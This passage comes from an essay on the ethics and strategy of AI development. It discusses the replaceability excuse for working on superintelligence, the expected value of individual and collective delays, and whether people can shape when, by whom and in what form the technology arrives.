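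Barnett's own estimates complicate the case for hurrying. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett gave a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on government payments, investments or charity. It points out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal of money, even though many wealthy people would rather they didn't. Drago replies that governments with oil money have often neglected their citizens because they don't depend on those citizens' work. If people's survival will depend on institutions for sharing wealth, even someone who expects automation to be good has a reason to prefer that it come later, so that there is time to build those institutions first.

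In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz thinks the founders' decision to start Mechanize makes sense if they believe that AGI is relatively far off, that the problems it brings will be easy to solve, and that faster development won't make those problems harder. He disagrees with these beliefs, but they are the right ones to argue about. Someone who accepts all three has a reason to hurry, and someone who rejects them has little, whether or not superintelligence is inevitable.

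### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer who thinks superintelligence is dangerous might still take a job building it, reasoning that the company would otherwise hire somebody else. This is the replaceability argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People who say they make no difference may mean that somebody else would do the same thing, or that their contribution is too small to matter.

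Glover used a story to answer the excuse about small contributions. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit steals one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit has done, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that a small share of a large harm still counts, in proportion to the size of the share.

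In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered cases where someone else's action is enough to cause the whole harm. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own.

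Two companies racing to finish the same dangerous system are in much the same position as Parfit's gunmen, so neither can excuse itself by pointing at the other. A replaceable engineer is in a different position, because the next applicant hasn't done anything yet. If the engineer refuses and the applicant accepts, the harm happens anyway. People who judge acts only by their consequences may then see nothing wrong with taking the job, while others, including Drago, think it matters who does the harm. Drago thinks "the incentives made me do it" is no better an excuse than "I was just following orders". He named technocalvinism after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance whom to save, because he thinks the view lets people build harmful technology and feel blameless.

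Cicero reports Chrysippus's observation that a cylinder won't start rolling until somebody pushes it, but then rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, competition may push every developer to move faster, but whether a particular company responds by skipping its safety tests depends partly on the people who run it.

The factual premise of the replaceability argument is also often false. The effect of leaving depends on the gap between the person who leaves and the replacement. If an engineer's work would bring superintelligence forward by ten hours, and the replacement would achieve 80 per cent as much, leaving delays it by two hours. The gap is probably small for jobs with thousands of qualified applicants, but not for the few researchers who can advance the most capable models. Drago cites reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta and accepted only after it added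 about half a billion more. A company would be unlikely to pay that much for someone it could easily replace.

Replaceability also weakens the case for building superintelligence for its benefits. If someone else would have built it just as soon, the builder can't take credit for any cures it leads to, just as they can't be blamed for a disaster.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, but each extra year of safety work beforehand lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If one company leaves the race and delays arrival by a month, the chance of disaster falls by 1/12 of a point. If all the developers agree to a two-year delay, it falls by two points, 24 times as much.

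Even a reduction in risk of eight hundredths of a percentage point matters if the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, so the table multiplies each reduction by 8 billion. Its first row assumes that 5,000 researchers together bring the arrival of superintelligence forward by five years, so one who leaves and isn't replaced delays it by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours.

| Who acts | Delay | Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected lives saved |
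|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher leaves | 9 hours | 0.001 points | 80,000 |
| One company leaves | 1 month | 0.08 points | 6.7 million |
| All developers agree to wait | 2 years | 2 points | 160 million |

The numbers are illustrative, but they show why Glover's point about small shares matters when the total harm is enormous. They also show why someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable could still support a long joint delay, such as the extra year or two that Dario Amodei asked for.

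Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the risk. The reduction could be close to zero if researchers need more capable models to study before they can make progress, or if companies spend the extra time on something else. A badly designed pause could even raise the risk. If developers kept buying chips during the pause, they might make a huge leap in capability when it ended and have less time to notice problems along the way.

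A company that drops out may also let a less careful one take the lead. Suppose its exit raises the chance that a careless developer finishes first by ten percentage points, and that a careless developer is two percentage points more likely to cause a disaster. That adds 0.2 points to the overall risk, more than twice the reduction from the month's delay. In this example, a careful company that wants to reduce the risk should stay.

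Any company can justify staying in the race by saying that its rivals are less careful. If three companies each believe this about the other two, at least two of them are wrong. A company's belief in its own caution is therefore weak evidence that it is cautious, and outsiders should give more weight to what it has given up for safety. A joint delay avoids this problem among the companies that join it, because they all slow down together. But if they are only a year ahead of everyone else, a two-year delay could still give the lead to a company that didn't join. The risk is smaller if that company depends on copying the leaders.

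Delay also postpones the benefits. About 60 million people die every year, and a superintelligence that went well might save many of them. If a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, which is more than superintelligence could save that year even by preventing every death. If it lowers the risk by only half a point, it saves 40 million, and the delay would lose more lives than it saved if superintelligence could have prevented more than two thirds of that year's deaths.

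This comparison treats all deaths alike. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas a disaster that killed everyone would also kill children and prevent all future generations from being born, which strengthens the case for waiting. But safety work probably gets less productive as researchers solve the easier problems. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk by two points, and each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. The third year then lowers it by only half a point, so someone who expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all deaths should stop waiting after two years. Delay is justified only until another year's gain in safety is worth less than the benefits it would postpone, which may be quite soon or a very long time away.

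### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

If superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, people can't choose whether someone builds it, but they may still influence when, by whom and in what form. Even if it is certain to arrive within ten years, delaying it from the third year to the ninth would triple the time for safety work.

Barnett and colleagues leave people less influence than this, because they think the order and manner of invention are largely fixed too. If they are right, people can choose little except the pace. But Barnett and colleagues also write that it may be possible to regulate how people use a technology, so by their own account the choice isn't only about pace.

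Who builds superintelligence could matter as much as when it is built. A private company, a dictatorship and a joint project of many governments might each build the same system but use it very differently. A law that made the builder answer to a legislature could therefore be worth passing even if it didn't delay the technology.

People could also influence the form of superintelligence by shaping what Vinge called the initial conditions. One way, which Drago describes, is differential technological development, or speeding up safer technologies so that they arrive before or instead of more dangerous ones. For example, people need not develop tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them. Governments did this with renewable energy, subsidising it long before it could compete with coal, and it is now often as cheap.

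Drago wants developers to do something similar with AI. He proposes superhuman tools for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also wants AI that people can run on their own machines, and models trained to serve one person, which his company is developing. He thinks the time for this is limited, because people who lose their jobs to AI will no longer have money for tools that help them work.

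Renewable energy is good evidence that subsidies can speed up the arrival of a substitute. But a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, whereas a set of narrow tools might not do everything a government or company wants from superintelligence. Drago admits he can't guarantee his approach will work. Putting powerful models on millions of private machines would also make it harder to enforce any limit on AI.

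People who are completely sure that superintelligence is coming will put all their effort into its timing and form. Borretti thinks this leads safety researchers to look for solutions to problems that may not have any. His example is a government that gets all its money from an automated economy and no longer needs its citizens. Researchers who take superintelligence for granted propose laws and institutions to protect people from such a government. Borretti doubts that any law could protect them for long, and would rather prevent the situation.

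Being 95 per cent sure that superintelligence is inevitable, rather than certain, makes a practical difference. An enforced international limit would be useful in both cases, because it would buy time if superintelligence is inevitable and might prevent it if it isn't. Other choices depend more on whether it is inevitable. A researcher who joins the most careful developer may make superintelligence safer if it is coming anyway, but if it isn't, may help bring about something people could have avoided.
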